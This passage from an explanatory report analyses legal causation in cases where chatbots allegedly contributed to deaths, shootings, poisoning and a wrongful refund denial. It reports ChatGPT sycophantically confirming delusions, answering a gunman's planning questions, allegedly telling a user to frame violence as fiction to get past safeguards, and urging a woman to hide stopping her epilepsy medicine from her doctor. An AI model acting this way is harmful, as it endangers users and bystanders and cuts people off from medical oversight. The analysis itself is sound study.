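| The chatbot created the delusion | The user had no delusions before heavy use, and the first one followed it |
| It worsened a delusion | The delusion came first, and the user declined faster once heavy use began |
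| It gave a delusion its content | A particular belief appears in the chatbot's replies before the user expresses it |
| It was drawn into a delusion already under way | The delusion came first, use rose afterwards, and the illness kept to its earlier course |

More than one of these can be true of the same person. A man may turn to a chatbot because he is becoming paranoid and then get worse because of its replies.

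Soelberg's long history of trouble does not by itself refute the first claim. The published accounts of his police record describe drinking, suicide attempts and disorderly conduct, but not delusions. The earliest public sign of a delusion is his conversation with Schmitt in December 2024. His lawyers say in Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* that he began using ChatGPT in early 2025. That would put the religious delusion first, but he was already posting videos that compared chatbots in October 2024. His account records could show how heavily he used ChatGPT before he spoke to Schmitt.

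The second claim fits the months that followed. His chats grew more delusional in May, he posted more than 60 videos in July, and he was dead by 5 August. An illness that was accelerating by itself would also produce this sequence, with more chatting as one of its symptoms. Heavy drinking can also bring on paranoia, and he was still buying alcohol in July, as the vodka order shows.

The exchange about the receipt is direct evidence for the third claim. Soelberg provided the receipt, and ChatGPT introduced the idea that it contained symbols. By contrast, Soelberg brought up the suspected poisoning himself, and ChatGPT agreed with him. To separate these two kinds of exchange throughout the log, a reader would have to find who first mentioned each belief.

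The content of Soelberg's delusions matters especially to Adams's estate, because he could have been just as ill and never harmed his mother if they had centered on someone else. If ChatGPT directed them at her, it could be a but-for cause of her death even if it didn't make his illness worse. But he lived with her and was in conflict with her, so he might have come to suspect her anyway.

### What clinicians and researchers have found

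Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, told The Wall Street Journal that he had treated 12 patients in a year who were hospitalized for mental-health emergencies involving AI. Doctors are therefore seeing such patients, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many of the 12 would have needed a hospital anyway. A psychiatrist known for his interest in the subject may also see more of these cases than his colleagues.

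In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the same university published a case report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat log showed the chatbot encouraging the idea and telling her she was not crazy. Her delusions resolved after she went into hospital and took antipsychotic medication. Three months later she was using chatbots intensively again, and the psychosis returned.

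Moore and colleagues at Stanford University collected conversations from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. In 2026 they published an analysis of 391,562 messages, which they had labelled using 28 codes. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Such claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but the claims may have kept people talking, or long conversations may have produced the claims. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users have such conversations, or whether people who came to no harm received similar replies.

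Nielsen and Osler (2026) wrote in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that the field had only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries, and no systematic empirical research. That slightly undervalues the log study, but it is right about cause, because none of these designs compares people who used a chatbot with similar people who did not. Studies of health records can at least try to make that comparison.

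Experiments can vary the chatbot while keeping the user the same if the user is simulated. In 2025 Yeung and colleagues ran 16 scripted scenarios of 12 messages each through eight language models, producing 1,536 replies. They scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how far it confirmed the user's delusion, and the average was 0.91. In 51 of the 128 conversations, or 40%, the model never suggested help or tried to steer the user to safety.

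Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, whose simulations included the Belgian man's case, had another model grade each reply on whether it made further harm more or less likely. It rated 37% of the replies as making matters worse and 53% as improving them. Psychosis was only one of the six conditions they simulated, and the grading model was given each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only in context. They tested four models, but not GPT-4o, which Soelberg used.

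In both experiments, the researchers scripted the user's decline. A simulated user who becomes more paranoid at the fourth stage does so whether the model has challenged or flattered him. The results are good evidence that chatbots often reinforce delusions and, because the models differed, that a design that reinforces them less is feasible. They are not evidence of how much a real person's beliefs change in response to a chatbot.

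### Stopping, restarting and the Naranjo scale

Doctors who monitor drug safety have long had to judge whether a drug caused a particular patient's reaction. One of their main tests is to see whether the reaction fades when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient takes it again. If it does both, coincidence is a less likely explanation. The test works only for reversible reactions, so doctors can't use it for a death.

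Each answer adds or subtracts points. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 a "probable" one, 1 to 4 a "possible" one, and 0 or less a "doubtful" one. The scale was made for drugs, and its questions about blood levels and placebos have no obvious equivalent for a chatbot. Five of the ten questions can still be asked about the San Francisco patient, and the other five score zero.

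| Question | Generous score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Did the symptoms follow the exposure? | +2 | +2 |
| Did they fade when it stopped? | +1 | 0 |
| Did they return when it resumed? | +2 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused them? | −1 | −1 |
| Did objective evidence confirm them? | +1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 (probable) | 1 (possible) |

The scores differ because other things changed whenever the woman's chatbot use did. Before the first episode she had lost sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and either can contribute to psychosis. In hospital she received antipsychotics, which could explain her recovery whether or not she stopped chatting. By the time she relapsed, she had stopped the antipsychotics and restarted the stimulant. Going back to the chatbot may have been an early symptom of the relapse.

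Without these other explanations, the fourth question would add two points instead of subtracting one, and the generous total would rise to 8. Even then, "probable" would only be the checklist's label for a range of scores, and a lawyer who presented it as proof that causation was more likely than not would be overclaiming.

A cleaner test would change only the chatbot. Doctors can't ethically expose a recovering patient to a chatbot that reinforces her delusions, but companies sometimes change their models for everyone at once. In August 2025, just after Soelberg's death, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic. The timing didn't depend on any one user's health, so a fall in delusional messages right afterwards would have suggested that GPT-4o had contributed to them. But within two days OpenAI gave paying subscribers the old model back, and the users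 most attached to it were probably the most likely to return.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

The press popularized the term "AI psychosis", and some researchers have adopted it. Yeung and colleagues define it as the onset or worsening of adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged interaction with AI. The psychiatrist Adrian Preda prefers "AI-induced psychosis" and calls it a new "complex clinical syndrome".

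Nielsen and Osler object that the definition is far too broad. It would include a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps badly after using a chatbot, although such a person usually knows the worry is a symptom and has not lost touch with reality. They list Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine among the best-known examples that people give the label, yet neither family's case depends on psychosis.

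They also argue that the content of a delusion is a poor guide to the illness causing it. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbors are spying on them, but they need different treatment. A belief that a chatbot is divine may likewise arise from several illnesses, and messianic, persecutory and romantic delusions existed long before chatbots.

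Supporters of a label can reply that doctors need a name for a condition before they can ask about it, report it and count cases. A psychiatrist who has heard of AI psychosis is more likely to ask a new patient about chatbots, and the answer could change the treatment. That is a good reason to have a name, but it doesn't justify the word "induced", which assumes that the chatbot caused the illness. Pierre and colleagues called their patient's illness "AI-associated", which means that the illness and the chatbot use occurred together, whether or not one caused the other.

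Nielsen and Osler acknowledge the danger. They suggest that a sycophantic chatbot can make someone feel that he shares a reality with another person while he becomes more isolated in a private one, a process they call "existential drift". This could happen without any delusion, so a count of psychosis cases would not include it.

### Taking the victim as found

OpenAI could argue that Soelberg's illness, not ChatGPT, explains what he did. American tort law limits that defense through the eggshell-skull rule, under which a defendant takes the victim as he finds him. Someone who carelessly taps a man with an unusually thin skull must pay for the fracture, even if the tap would only have bruised an ordinary person. California's standard jury instructions apply the rule to anyone "more susceptible to injury than a normally healthy person".

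The rule can cover mental illness too. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corp.* (1970), a 14-year-old girl was in a minor car accident and suffered no bodily injuries. She began to behave strangely within minutes, and doctors later diagnosed schizophrenia. The defendants argued that she was already predisposed to the illness. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had led jurors to treat the accident and her predisposition as competing explanations, when the accident could have triggered an illness she was prone to.

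The same court said the defendants could still use evidence that the girl would probably have developed schizophrenia anyway to reduce the damages. OpenAI could similarly offer evidence that Soelberg was likely to die early or remain severely ill whatever ChatGPT wrote. The evidence would have to be about Soelberg himself, because early symptoms often don't progress to psychosis. In a staging model that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took from clinical research, the risk of developing psychosis is 11% for people with moderate early symptoms and 28% for those with severe ones.

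Under the rule, Soelberg's estate must still prove that OpenAI was at fault and that ChatGPT made a difference. If he would have killed his mother and himself when he did even without ChatGPT, his vulnerability is irrelevant. The rule also leaves open whether his suicide was a superseding cause.

It helps Adams's estate less directly, because the vulnerable person was her son. His illness is part of the explanation for why he killed her, and OpenAI can argue that a killing by a third person is a superseding cause. Her estate's best reply is that confirming a user's delusions about a named person is careless partly because the user might become violent. To succeed, the estate would have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen that danger to people who had never used ChatGPT.

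## Help with planning and failure to warn in the Florida State and Tumbler Ridge shootings

Suzanne Adams's estate must show that OpenAI should have foreseen a danger to someone outside the conversation. The families of people shot in two school attacks must show the same, although their cases concern planning more than delusion. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded five or six other people. On 10 February 2026, according to police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself.

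In the Florida case, the main allegation is that ChatGPT gave the gunman practical help. In the Canadian case, it is that OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account eight months before the attack but did not tell the police.

### The Florida State messages

Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student at the university, with both murders. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to begin on 19 October 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The news site Florida Phoenix obtained more than 13,000 messages between him and ChatGPT, going back to March 2024. He asked it almost daily about things like homework, clothes and relationships, and told it several times that he was suicidal.

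On the morning of the Florida State shooting, the suspect asked ChatGPT how the country would react to an attack at the university, what makes such attacks national news, when the student union was busiest and how to operate his guns. ChatGPT answered, and at one point asked what he planned to use his ammunition for, but only to recommend something suitable.

The gunman asked ChatGPT his last question three minutes before the shooting began, but the answer probably did not affect who died. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in federal court in May 2026, Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman how to operate a shotgun, that the shotgun failed to fire, and that he went back to his car for a handgun. She also alleges that ChatGPT had explained the handgun to him. Her claim about practical help therefore depends mainly on ChatGPT's earlier answers.

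### When a search would have done as well

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers with "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The company had said much the same in January 2025, after a man who had consulted ChatGPT about explosives blew up a truck in Las Vegas.

This defense is that the chatbot was not a but-for cause of the shooting, because the gunman would have found the same facts and done the same thing without it. To succeed, OpenAI needs to show not only that the facts were public but also that the gunman was likely to look for them, find them in time and act on them in the same way.

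He probably didn't need the chatbot to answer most of the reported questions. He already had the guns, which Joshi alleges he got from his stepmother, and basic instructions for common guns are easy to find. A student can learn when the union is crowded by walking past it. Someone who had decided to kill people would hardly have given up over a fact that took a minute to find, and he might have gone ahead without it. A chatbot that refused these questions and did nothing else would probably not have prevented the shooting.

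Even if the gunman could have found the same answer through a search, this defense shows only that the chatbot was replaceable. Under Chockler and Halpern's method, the chatbot's answer is still a cause if the gunman used it. A civil court applying the but-for test would usually find that the answer was not a cause. The usual exception, for causes that would each have been enough to produce the harm, would not apply because it covers only causes that actually contributed, and nobody made the search.

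The defense is weaker if the chatbot's speed made a difference. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told Mother Jones (2026) that people can now create in minutes an action plan they could not have assembled themselves. Someone in a brief rage might calm down during an afternoon of searching. Ikner's log gives little support to that argument, because it shows that he had asked about the Oklahoma City bomber nearly a year earlier and had plenty of time to search.

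Tailored answers can matter more. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT identified the guns and ammunition from photographs, whereas someone using a search engine has to know what to type. The advantage grows with the number of things a plan requires. Suppose an attacker needs 20 pieces of information and has a 95% chance of finding each one without help. If the chances are independent, he has a 36% chance of finding them all (0.95^20). In Finland, a boy who stabbed three girls at his school had made hundreds of queries to ChatGPT over nearly four months, according to court documents that CNN cited. But attackers can often do without much of what they look up, and the Florida attack needed few facts that were hard to find.

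If the chatbot encouraged the attack, it doesn't matter whether the facts it gave were available elsewhere. Joshi alleges that the conversations "emboldened and encouraged" the gunman (quoted in Waagmeester, 2026, *Alleged FSU shooter was 'co-conspiring' with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges*). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged harm. In the published excerpts, ChatGPT helped the gunman far too readily but did not urge him to attack.

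ChatGPT's willingness to answer might have encouraged Ikner. One threat assessor with psychiatric expertise told Mother Jones that technical answers give insecure people "a feeling of power". He based this on about half a dozen confidential cases, without a comparison group of similar people who had used a search engine, so it is a reasonable hypothesis but weak evidence about Ikner. When the magazine's reporter asked ChatGPT about preparing a rifle and hinted at a sinister purpose, it replied with tips and a cheerful remark. The test took place a year after the shooting, so it is better evidence about OpenAI's safeguards in 2026 than about what influenced Ikner.

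Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and has said that a person in ChatGPT's place would face a murder charge. A human accomplice could be guilty even if the killer could have found the same help elsewhere, because criminal law generally does not require an accomplice's help to be a but-for cause. But the accomplice would have to know what the killer was planning and intend to help, so Uthmeier's comparison replaces the problem of causation with one of intent, which software does not have in the legal sense.

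### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT account on which Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police. Mother Jones reports that company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and banned the account. She opened another one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

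A wounded girl's mother sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026, and seven families sued in the United States in April. Survivors filed 30 more complaints in San Francisco on 2 September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The survivors allege that the investigators who read the chats found a credible threat to "real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that public relations played any part and called the allegation about the head of that department "absolutely false".

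The dispute over who decided not to report to the police matters to fault, and perhaps to punitive damages. It doesn't affect factual cause, because the police received no report either way.

### How a failure to act can cause a death

When a defendant is accused of failing to act, a court has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had acted. By that test alone, a relative's, doctor's or friend's failure to speak up might also have been a but-for cause of the shooting. The law limits liability for omissions to people who had a duty to act.

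A report from OpenAI could have prevented the shooting only if several later steps had also succeeded. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones succeeded.

| Step | What had to happen | Cautious estimate | Favorable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The report reached the right police officers and identified the user | 95% | 95% |
| Assessment | They recognized the danger | 60% | 90% |
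| Lawful action | They had legal grounds to do something useful, such as removing guns | 50% | 85% |
| Prevention | That action stopped an attack eight months later | 50% | 80% |
| All four | | 14% | 58% |

In the cautious column, the chance of success falls from 95% to 57%, then 29%, then 14%. No step is hopeless, but all four must succeed, so the report would probably have failed. For the overall chance to exceed 50%, the steps would need to average about 84% each.

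What the police already knew could raise or lower these estimates. Mother Jones reports that officers went to the family's home in 2023 after Van Rootselaar started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. The police had once taken guns from the home and later returned them. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. An officer who knew this history had more reason to take violent chats seriously than an OpenAI reviewer who saw only the chats, which raises the chance of a sound assessment. The earlier interventions also show that Canadian law had allowed forceful action in her case.

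But those interventions had not prevented the attack. The guns the police had taken were not the ones she used, so taking the same guns again might not have helped. The effect of a visit in June 2025 might also have worn off by February. However, a report on file could have led doctors or police to respond more strongly the next time she came to their attention. The chance that a report would have prevented the attack is therefore very uncertain, and a plaintiff would need evidence about her care, her access to guns and local police practice to show that it was above one half.

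A report could have been worthwhile even with a small chance of preventing the attack. With a 14% chance of preventing it entirely, a report would have saved just over one of the eight victims on average. Losing that chance is a serious loss, but a court that requires causation to be more likely than not would award nothing for it.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said after the news broke that OpenAI appeared to have had "the opportunity to prevent this horrific loss of life". That is fair if he meant that a call to the police might have prevented the deaths. It would be too strong to say that a call would have saved the victims, or that it would have changed nothing because the police already knew about the shooter.

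The families could also ask what would have happened if OpenAI had detected the second account. If that account contained warnings closer to the attack, the effect of a report based on them would have had less time to fade. A threat assessor told Mother Jones that perpetrators often get around bans and continue. A company that bans a dangerous user without watching for their return can end up knowing less about them than before.

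The Tumbler Ridge case may involve active help as well as omission. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarizes a September magazine article alleging that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. The article does not describe its sources. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) covers another media report, which alleges that ChatGPT advised her on weapons accessories and took part in graphic violent fantasies. The weapons advice would have helped cause the deaths only if she used it in the attack and could not have managed without it. The fantasies would raise the question of whether ChatGPT encouraged her, which a search engine could not have done in the same way.

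### The duty to warn

The best-known American duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning the victim or telling the police.

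To win a failure-to-warn claim against OpenAI, a family would have to prove both that the company had a duty to report Van Rootselaar and that the police would probably have stopped her if it had. A report might not have been enough. In the Tarasoff case, the campus police received one, and Tatiana Tarasoff was still killed.

Extending the therapist's duty to a chatbot company is a large step. A therapist treats a limited number of patients and is trained to assess them, and Poddar's therapist had a particular victim to protect. OpenAI's reviewers see only what a user types. Still, the company chose to have people review chats for signs of violence, so it is hard to argue that it could never be expected to act on what they found.

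That argument is less useful to Joshi, because there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI read Ikner's messages before the shooting. She alleges that any thinking human would have recognized the danger and that ChatGPT should have alerted a person. The clearest warnings came in about the last two and a half hours before the attack, and nobody could have acted on the final one in time. Her causal chain also needs an extra first step, in which software picks out the dangerous messages. If that step had a 50% chance of success, the favorable estimate of 58% in the table would fall to 29%.

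In September 2026 OpenAI asked the Florida federal court to dismiss Joshi's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. There was no known ruling on the motion as of early December.

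Judge Conway's order in the Setzer case helps Joshi somewhat on both duty and free speech, but it does not bind the judge in Tallahassee, and it concerned harm to a user. OpenAI can also argue, as in the Adams case, that the killing is a superseding cause. Joshi would answer that such a killing is the very risk a safer chatbot should have guarded against.

### A lower threshold and more false alarms

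After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Sam Altman apologized to the community for not alerting the police. OpenAI also made its criteria for referring cases to police more flexible, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. In August 2025 it had said that it might refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI told Canadian officials in February 2026 that it would have reported the account it had banned if the new criteria had applied at the time.

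This shows that OpenAI could have made a report, but not that the police would have prevented the attack. American courts also generally bar plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence.

A lower threshold for reporting users to the police would produce many false reports, because ChatGPT had more than 800 million users and very few of them were planning attacks. Suppose 80 were planning a shooting, and screening caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the other users. The police would receive 72 correct reports and about 8,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% would be correct. Innocent people would face police visits over fiction or dark jokes, and officers who saw so many false alarms might take the next report less seriously, which would make any one report less likely to save a life. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that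 such monitoring produces many false alarms and that the police often mishandle the reports they get.

British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest in March 2026. It will examine the role of AI, possible failures of state systems, how Van Rootselaar got her weapons, and mental health care in remote areas (JURIST, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). These cover most of the steps between a report to police and a prevented attack. Officers' accounts of what they would have done with a report in June 2025 will be influenced by hindsight, so the inquest would learn more from how they handled similar reports that year. The chats should also become easier to assess, since OpenAI has lost a bid to keep them secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

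## Acting on a wrong answer about a refund, a salt substitute and a medicine

OpenAI argued that the Florida State gunman could have found the same facts elsewhere, and nobody disputed that those facts were correct. That defense is weaker when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, because a search might have turned up the right one. In three well-known cases, people allegedly acted on wrong or dangerous answers. An airline passenger paid too much for two flights, a man poisoned himself with a salt substitute, and a woman with epilepsy stopped taking her medicine and died.

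All three claims depend on reliance. A user relied on an answer if he believed it, acted on it, and would have acted differently without it. The last condition is the but-for test applied to a decision. Someone who eats a mushroom and then asks a chatbot whether it was safe has not relied on the reply, and neither has someone who would have eaten it regardless of the reply.

### The bereavement fare

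Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests made after travel.

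Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto, bought one home five days later, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by.

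Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, accepted that Moffatt had trusted the chatbot and would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Moffatt's conduct supported this. Moffatt looked into the reduced fares before booking, phoned the airline to ask how large the discount was, and pursued the refund for months. The early steps are particularly good evidence because Moffatt took them before there was any dispute.

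The law also required the reliance to be reasonable. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That was his description of the argument, not the airline's wording. He rejected it because the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website. The argument was about who should pay, and it did not change the fact that Moffatt had relied on the answer.

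To calculate the loss, Rivers compared what Moffatt paid with what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. An Air Canada employee had quoted that fare by telephone as about $380 each way, and the airline offered no other figure. The comparison, in Canadian dollars and including taxes and fees, is as follows.

| Flight | Price paid | Price with the bereavement fare |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto | $794.98 | $464.23 |
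| Toronto to Vancouver | $845.38 | $505.25 |
| Both | $1,640.36 | $969.48 |

The difference is $670.88, but Rivers awarded $650.88 because he made two $10 errors in addition. He put the discounted outward flight at $474.23, which is $10 too high, and the total Moffatt paid at $1,630.36, which is $10 too low. Interest and tribunal fees brought the order to $812.02.

Even this small sum depends on what Moffatt would have done if the chatbot had answered correctly. If Moffatt would have stayed home, the loss was $1,640 minus the value of the trip, which is hard to estimate after a death in the family. If Moffatt would have claimed the discount before leaving, the loss was the difference between the two fares. The award fits the second possibility, although Rivers's finding that Moffatt would not have flown at full fare fits both.

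Reliance was unusually easy to prove because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and booked the first flight the same day, and Air Canada produced almost no evidence. The case provides little evidence about language models because the airline did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The salt substitute

In August 2025 three doctors published *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), a report on a 60-year-old man who had arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, but his paranoia soon worsened and he began hallucinating, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He had been eating sodium bromide instead of table salt (sodium chloride) for three months.

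The evidence that bromide made him ill is strong. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the normal upper limit, and he recovered in hospital. Doctors used to prescribe bromide as a sedative, and BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that bromism, or bromide poisoning, was once linked to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions.

The evidence that ChatGPT led him to bromide is much weaker. He told the doctors that he had read about the harms of table salt and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. They never saw the chat log, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. ChatGPT said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

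This test makes the man's story more believable because it shows that the model could produce such an answer, but it does not show what the model told him. He may have asked something different or used another version, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Bromide does replace chloride in some chemical uses, and the doctors thought that what he read probably concerned other purposes, such as cleaning. ChatGPT may therefore have given a correct answer about chemistry that he misapplied to food. If so, its failure was that it did not ask what the substitute was for.

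A better test would put several plausible questions to the same version of the model a hundred times each. If bromide appeared in 60 of 100 replies to a question about chemistry but in only one of 100 replies to a question about diet, the man's exact wording would matter a great deal, and nobody could recover it without the log.

It is also uncertain whether he would have eaten bromide anyway. He had studied nutrition in college and had already decided to give up chloride, so his motive did not come from ChatGPT. But common salt substitutes consist mainly of potassium chloride, so he needed a more unusual idea, which makes it more likely that the chatbot mattered. However, information about the dangers of bromide was easy to find, and he ate it for three months without heeding any. He might have trusted an online forum just as quickly.

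Several headlines and summaries went further than the doctors, whose own title claimed only that AI had "influenced" the case. Newser's *Maybe Don't Use ChatGPT for Health Advice* (2025) said that the man "was likely advised that sodium bromide was an alternative to table salt". The doctors' test asked about replacing chloride, which is a different question, so it cannot show that advice about food was likely. Dolan's *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (2025) says more cautiously in its text that AI "may have" influenced the psychosis. But its headline gives the chatbot too large a part in the diagnosis, which depended on what the man had swallowed, not where he got the idea. A writer in Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that AI "stole the stage" from the illness, which was more useful to psychiatrists.

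OpenAI did not dispute the man's account when Live Science asked about it for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. A spokesperson said the company's terms state that its services are not meant for diagnosis or treatment. The spokesperson also cited the clause about sole sources of truth from the Raine case, which is more relevant here because the man apparently believed something false. But the clause mainly helps OpenAI argue that his reliance was unreasonable. A warning prevents reliance only if the user reads and heeds it, and few people read the terms of use before asking a chatbot a question.

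### The epilepsy medicine

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died around 12 February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 27 October, adding their case to the coordinated California suits. *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds* (Cara, 2026) summarizes their complaint. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures, and encouraged her to keep this from her doctor.

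The written evidence is far better than in the bromide case. The New York Times had access to all of Wan's transcripts, more than 270,000 messages. In 2025 she and ChatGPT exchanged about 1,500 a week, on subjects from relationships to health insurance. She almost certainly consulted it closely, so the dispute is likely to be about what she would have done without it.

Wan had her own reasons for wanting to reduce the drug. Lamotrigine worked after other medicines had failed or caused serious side effects, but it sometimes made it hard for her to find words. In November 2025 Amazon cut her job, and she had only months to find another employer if she wanted to stay in the United States. She was afraid the side effects would ruin her interviews, and in January she began asking ChatGPT about a lower dose.

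ChatGPT may still have turned that wish into a decision. 凤凰网's *31岁华人女工程师停药后死亡，家属指控ChatGPT指导减药并起诉OpenAI* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, says the family alleges that ChatGPT linked a lower dose to better fluency and gave Wan high hopes of recovery. It also cites an analysis of the transcripts that found at least 158 expressions of worry about the reduction. OpenAI could argue from that number that Wan knew the risk and chose to take it, while her parents could argue that someone who hesitated so often might have stopped if ChatGPT had given her a reason to.

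#### The schedule

The schedule may have mattered less than the headlines suggest. Wan could have stopped taking lamotrigine without one, and stopping abruptly is more dangerous than reducing the dose gradually. If she would otherwise have stopped at once, the schedule could even have lowered her risk. If she would otherwise have kept taking the drug, the schedule probably made stopping seem manageable and so contributed to her death.

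The speed of the reduction was not obviously the problem either. The drug's American label advises stopping it gradually, over at least two weeks, and 25 days is longer than that. But the label is written for prescribers, who can weigh the risk of stopping and arrange another treatment. For Wan the greater danger was probably losing the drug that prevented her seizures, with nothing to replace it and no one watching for their return. A slower schedule might not have saved her, but she would have had a better chance if the chatbot had refused to plan the reduction and kept sending her back to her doctors. Cara reports that ChatGPT did advise her at times to talk to her doctor.

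#### The missing doctor

The allegation about secrecy is more damaging. Wan had an appointment with her primary-care doctor on 29 January, about two weeks before she died, and her parents allege that ChatGPT told her beforehand not to mention the reduction. The doctor ordered a blood test that would have revealed the drug's falling level, but she declined it. ChatGPT then praised her "very robust avoidance strategy".

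The praise came after she had refused the test, so it cannot have caused the refusal, though it may have encouraged her to keep hiding the reduction. ChatGPT's advice before the appointment matters more because, if she would otherwise have told the doctor, it removed a good chance of rescue while there was still time to restore the dose. To prove this, her parents would need evidence of how open she had been with doctors before and how the doctor would have responded.

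Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* also reports an allegation that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license. That would help to show fault but not causation, because unlicensed advice can harm a patient only if she follows it.

#### The risk of seizures

The medical examiner attributed Wan's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, in which a person with epilepsy dies without another evident cause, often after a seizure. Her blood contained a fifth of the therapeutic level of lamotrigine, according to 凤凰网. This confirms that she had reduced the drug. But about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy die this way each year, including some who take their medicine, so her parents must also show that she would not have died if she had kept taking her full dose.

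Faught and colleagues (2008), in *Nonadherence to antiepileptic drugs and increased mortality*, followed more than 33,000 American patients and found that the death rate was 3.3 times as high in periods when they did not take their medicine as prescribed. The formula for the probability of causation gives (3.3 − 1)/3.3, or about a 70% chance that missed medicine caused a death in such a period. This estimate is rough because the study counted deaths from all causes, and people who skip their medicine may differ from others in ways that also affect their health. For Wan, who had stopped completely and whose seizures had resisted other drugs, the probability may well be higher.

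ChatGPT was a but-for cause of the death only if stopping the drug killed her and she would not have stopped it without ChatGPT. If the chance of the first is 70%, the chance of the second must exceed about 71% for the chance that both are true to exceed 50%. If the first is 90%, the second must exceed about 56%. So even if the medical evidence is strong, the case may still depend on whether she would have stopped the drug without ChatGPT.

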